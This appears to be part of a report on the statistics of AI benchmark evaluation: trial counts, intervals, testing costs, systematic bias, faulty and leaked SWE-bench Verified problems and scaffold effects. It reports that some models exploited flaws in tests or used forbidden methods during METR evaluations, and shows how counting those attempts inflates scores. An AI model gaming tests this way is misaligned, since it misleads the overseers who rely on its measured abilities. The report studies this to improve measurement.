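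A success shows that a model can do a task only if it is genuine. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing is right a quarter of the time. Graders also make mistakes, and more attempts lead to more of them. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failures, a model that cannot do the task would appear to succeed three times in 300 attempts, on average. A person therefore needs to read the record of any success that matters. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an independent evaluator, in which 7 of 164 attempts exploited flaws in the tests. Counting those attempts as successes would have put the model's score well above that of human experts.

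A single success doesn't show how often a behaviour will occur. Jones and colleagues point out that a search designed to provoke a behaviour can find examples too rare to matter in ordinary use. It can also miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

Ruling out a capability is much harder. If 300 attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 1% for those prompts, tools and time limits, but someone with better tools might still succeed. Even under identical conditions, if the success rate were 1%, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. To keep that attacker's chance of success below 10%, the success rate per attempt must be below about one in 9,500, and showing that takes roughly 28,000 independent attempts without a success.

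## What published scores disclose, and which errors repeats cannot remove

Most developers who publish a model's benchmark score run each item only a few times, often five. That can be enough to support a claim about a large difference, if readers know which kinds of variation the stated uncertainty includes. Faulty tests, a weak scaffold or an unreliable server can shift every trial in the same direction, and more repeats cannot correct this.

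### Trials and intervals in recent reports

Developers usually publish a system card, a long document of test results, with each new model. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic averages most capability scores over five trials per item. The summary table bolds the best score in each row and gives no uncertainty intervals. On the programming benchmark FrontierCode, Opus 5 scored 53.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5%, a gap far too small to rank them.

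The same card does give 95% intervals for an automated audit of the model's behaviour, which ran two investigations from each of about 1,600 instructions. Anthropic calculated these intervals by bootstrap. Two investigations that start from the same instruction probably turn out alike, so if the bootstrap treated all 3,200 or so investigations as independent, the intervals could be up to 29% too narrow. Resampling instructions, and keeping each one's two investigations together, avoids this.

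Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 has intervals on more charts. The intervals for ProgramBench, where agents rebuild 166 programs, come from the variance across tasks. On a legal benchmark with 1,235 tasks, Anthropic reports that the model met every criterion in 19.09% of cases, "± 0.92, n=5". A figure in this form can mean at least three things.

| If 0.92 is | 95% interval | What the interval describes |
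|---|---|---|
| the standard deviation between runs | ±1.1 points | these 1,235 tasks |
| half the width of a 95% interval | ±0.9 points | these 1,235 tasks |
| a standard error that includes the choice of tasks | ±1.8 points | similar tasks in general |

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) gives the formula for its intervals, which are based on the variation between runs. Roig ran most models eight times on 570 office tasks, such as querying a database, and adds that eight runs leave the standard deviation uncertain by about 27%.

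These intervals do not include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which matters because the 570 items are only 19 templates with 30 versions each. If versions of one template are as alike as the mathematics problems in Qiu's pilot, with an intraclass correlation of 0.74, the 570 items measure performance on office work in general only as precisely as 25 independent items would. A score of 50% would then have a standard error of 10 points.

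Outside evaluators often have less access and time. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks.

A few reports also show how consistently a model succeeds. Snorkel AI (2026) runs every task in the programming benchmark Senior SWE-Bench three times and publishes pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3.

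### Official guidance

NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on running benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked for comments on the draft by 31 March 2026 and noted that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. NIST separately published the statistical models of Keller and colleagues.

According to Princeton University's comment, the draft treats the number of trials per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It names two sources of variation, the random sampling of answers and the choice of items, and warns that the analysis may not account for prompt format or task environment.

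The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, which is right for claims about consistency but goes too far for averages when new items are plentiful. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 five times on each of 1,000 files from BenchCAD, a benchmark of 17,900 computer-aided design problems. Testing it once on each of 5,000 different files would have taken the same number of trials and estimated the average for the whole benchmark more precisely.

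### What a one-point claim costs

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists a cost of $8,708 for running that model on the company's Intelligence Index, a set of ten evaluations. Snorkel AI lists average output-token costs of $0.53 to $3.43 for Senior SWE-Bench, depending on the model. If those are costs per attempt, one run of 500 similar tasks costs $265 to $1,715, excluding input tokens.

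According to the power formula, if the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes two runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs of each. The table gives the total for two equally expensive agents.

| Benchmark | One run | 5-point claim, 4 runs | 1-point claim, 72 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks at $0.53 | $265 | $1,060 | $19,080 |
| 500 tasks at $3.43 | $1,715 | $6,860 | $123,480 |
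| Ten-evaluation index | $8,708 | about $35,000 | about $627,000 |

The last row is probably too high, because an average of ten evaluations may vary less than a single benchmark, and the $8,708 may already include some repeats.

Costs like these already limit what testers do. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that testers usually run a benchmark such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, 8 to 32 times. To save money, it used only four runs when it compared companies that host open models. Roig left out Llama 3.1 405B because eight runs would have taken almost 30,000 calls to a large, slow model. A strict rule on repeats could therefore lead small research groups to test fewer large models.

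Evaluators can reduce the testing they need by claiming only larger differences. In the table, supporting a claim of a 5-point difference takes an eighteenth as much testing as supporting a 1-point claim. Evaluators can also run fewer items. The subsets described earlier work well when agents differ clearly, but on some benchmarks, distinguishing close competitors requires nearly the full set.

Sharing results is the most promising response because it spreads the cost of testing without weakening the claim. If developers publish every trial's outcome, others can estimate both variances and make paired comparisons without running more trials, as long as the settings match. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a July 2026 programme that shares the testing itself. Outside experts contribute datasets, and NIST tests leading models on them and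 returns comparative results. Developers can't access the data, so they can't train on it.

### More runs around the wrong value

Random error averages zero over many trials, while systematic error, or bias, does not. If every run is off by a bias b and runs also vary with standard deviation σ, the average of n runs has

mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

Repeats reduce random error but not a bias shared by every run. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that models scored up to 3% higher on SWE-bench Verified through its newer Responses interface than through the older one that many testers use. Suppose the older interface lowers every run by 3 points and the standard deviation between runs, σ, is 1.5 points. Averaging more runs would reduce the random error, but the expected score would still be 3 points too low.

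| Runs | 95% interval | Typical total error | Chance that the interval contains the newer interface's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.9 points | 3.4 points | 48% |
| 4 | ±1.5 points | 3.1 points | 2% |
| 16 | ±0.7 points | 3.0 points | almost 0% |

The extra runs make the interval less likely to contain the right value, because it narrows around the wrong one.

A grading rule can affect a score far more than an interface does. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden methods, and its estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts.

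| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The first interval describes chance variation under one rule, and changing the rule moves the estimate far outside that interval. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. More runs could narrow the intervals but could not show which rule best reflects the model's ability.

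### Faulty and leaked problems in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

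In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, one description included only one of the three bugs its tests checked for. The remaining seven had other faults.

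OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. Some of those may be faulty too, so 82 is the minimum number of faulty problems in the whole benchmark.

The other defect was leakage, because the problems and their solutions come from public code that AI developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes.

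Faulty tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, so together they can reverse a ranking. For example, agent A might be able to fix 90% of real bugs and agent B 85%, while the tests for the 82 faulty problems reject every solution except the original one. If B has memorised the original solutions and A has never seen them, B passes all 82 and A fails them all. A then scores 75.2% and B 87.5%. Ten runs of each would give intervals of about one point on either side but would not remove the weaker agent's 12-point lead.

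In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had scored 96.0% on the benchmark over five trials. On average, then, it failed 20 problems per run and passed at least 62 of the 82 that OpenAI judged faulty. It may have learned the original fixes in training or guessed the unstated requirements, or the audit may have been too strict. If the trials were independent, the standard error from chance is at most 0.4 points on these 500 problems, but that precision doesn't show which explanation is right.

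Repeats did help OpenAI find the faults. A strong model may fail a problem once through bad luck, but if it keeps failing over 64 runs, engineers have a reason to inspect the test.

Correcting a benchmark can change the gap between models as well as their scores. In July, Opus 5 scored 70.6% and Fable 5 66.1% on OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 computer-use tasks. After the benchmark's creators and Anthropic corrected faults in the tasks and grading, the models scored 75.4% and 72.9% respectively in new runs. The gap fell from 4.5 points to 2.5.

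### Settings that change the score

Testers can get very different results from the same model without any fault in the benchmark. The table gives some reported differences.

| What changed | Benchmark and model | Difference | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | up to 11% | Epoch AI |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | up to 15% | Epoch AI |
| Programming interface | τ-bench, a MiniMax model | 23 points | Epoch AI |
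| Reasoning effort | FrontierBench, Opus 5 | 19 points | Anthropic |
| Judge model | DRACO (research reports) | 10 to 25 points | Anthropic |

A model's score also depends on the company that hosts it. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different providers and found that some providers rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit, cut answers short or allowed less output than they advertised. One provider did not receive the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Such problems affected newer models more, and people most want to test a model when it is new.

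In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. If 5% of requests still fail after the retries and the model would otherwise answer 80% correctly, its score is 76% however often the tester repeats the benchmark. For its public results, Epoch AI normally clears such errors before reporting a score.

Leaving out broken items creates a different kind of uncertainty. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when testing o3 and o4-mini, because of technical difficulties. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

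A bias that affects all systems equally cancels out when their scores are compared. In the DRACO tests, changing the judge shifted the systems' scores but preserved their ranking. Biases are less likely to cancel in Anthropic's summary table for Opus 5, because its figures for rival models come from their developers or from public leaderboards.

Anthropic itself also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierBench, a set of 74 command-line tasks, with the same scaffold as Opus 5. Opus 5 led by 6.9 points with the shared scaffold and by 8.9 in the summary table, where GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Epoch AI says a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do.

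Testers can turn some systematic errors into random ones by sampling the settings as well as the items. If a claim concerns scaffolds in general, and two randomly chosen scaffolds give scores 11 points apart, their average has a standard error of about 5.5 points. More runs with the same two scaffolds won't reduce this error much, but adding other scaffolds will. Sampling scaffolds doesn't help with a wrong answer key, which is wrong for every scaffold.

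### What a report should state

Readers need at least the following to judge a published score:

- the number of items, where they came from and which ones the tester left out;
- the number of trials per item, and how the tester counted timeouts, server errors and cheating;
- the variance within and between items, and which of them the interval includes;
- how many attempts, settings or candidates the tester tried, and how the tester chose the reported one;
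- the model version, scaffold, provider, temperature, reasoning effort, limits on time and tokens, and any judge model.

Testers often leave out how they chose the reported result, but Anthropic states that its FrontierCode comparison used each model's best score from five effort levels. If all five levels were equally good and each score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the best score would be about 1.7 points too high on average. For the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each of the six problems, and human experts graded the first of each four. Because that choice was fixed in advance, Anthropic could not pick the best-looking solution.

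Readers can calculate standard errors themselves if they have the variances. Suppose an agent solves 62% of 500 independently chosen tasks over five trials each, with a within-item variance of 0.11 and a between-item variance of 0.126. The standard error is 0.7 points for those tasks and 1.7 points for similar tasks in general. A second agent that scores 60% with the same within-item variance is behind by 2.1 standard errors of the difference on those 500 tasks. Readers also need both agents' results on each task to make a paired comparison and find out whether the lead extends to other tasks.
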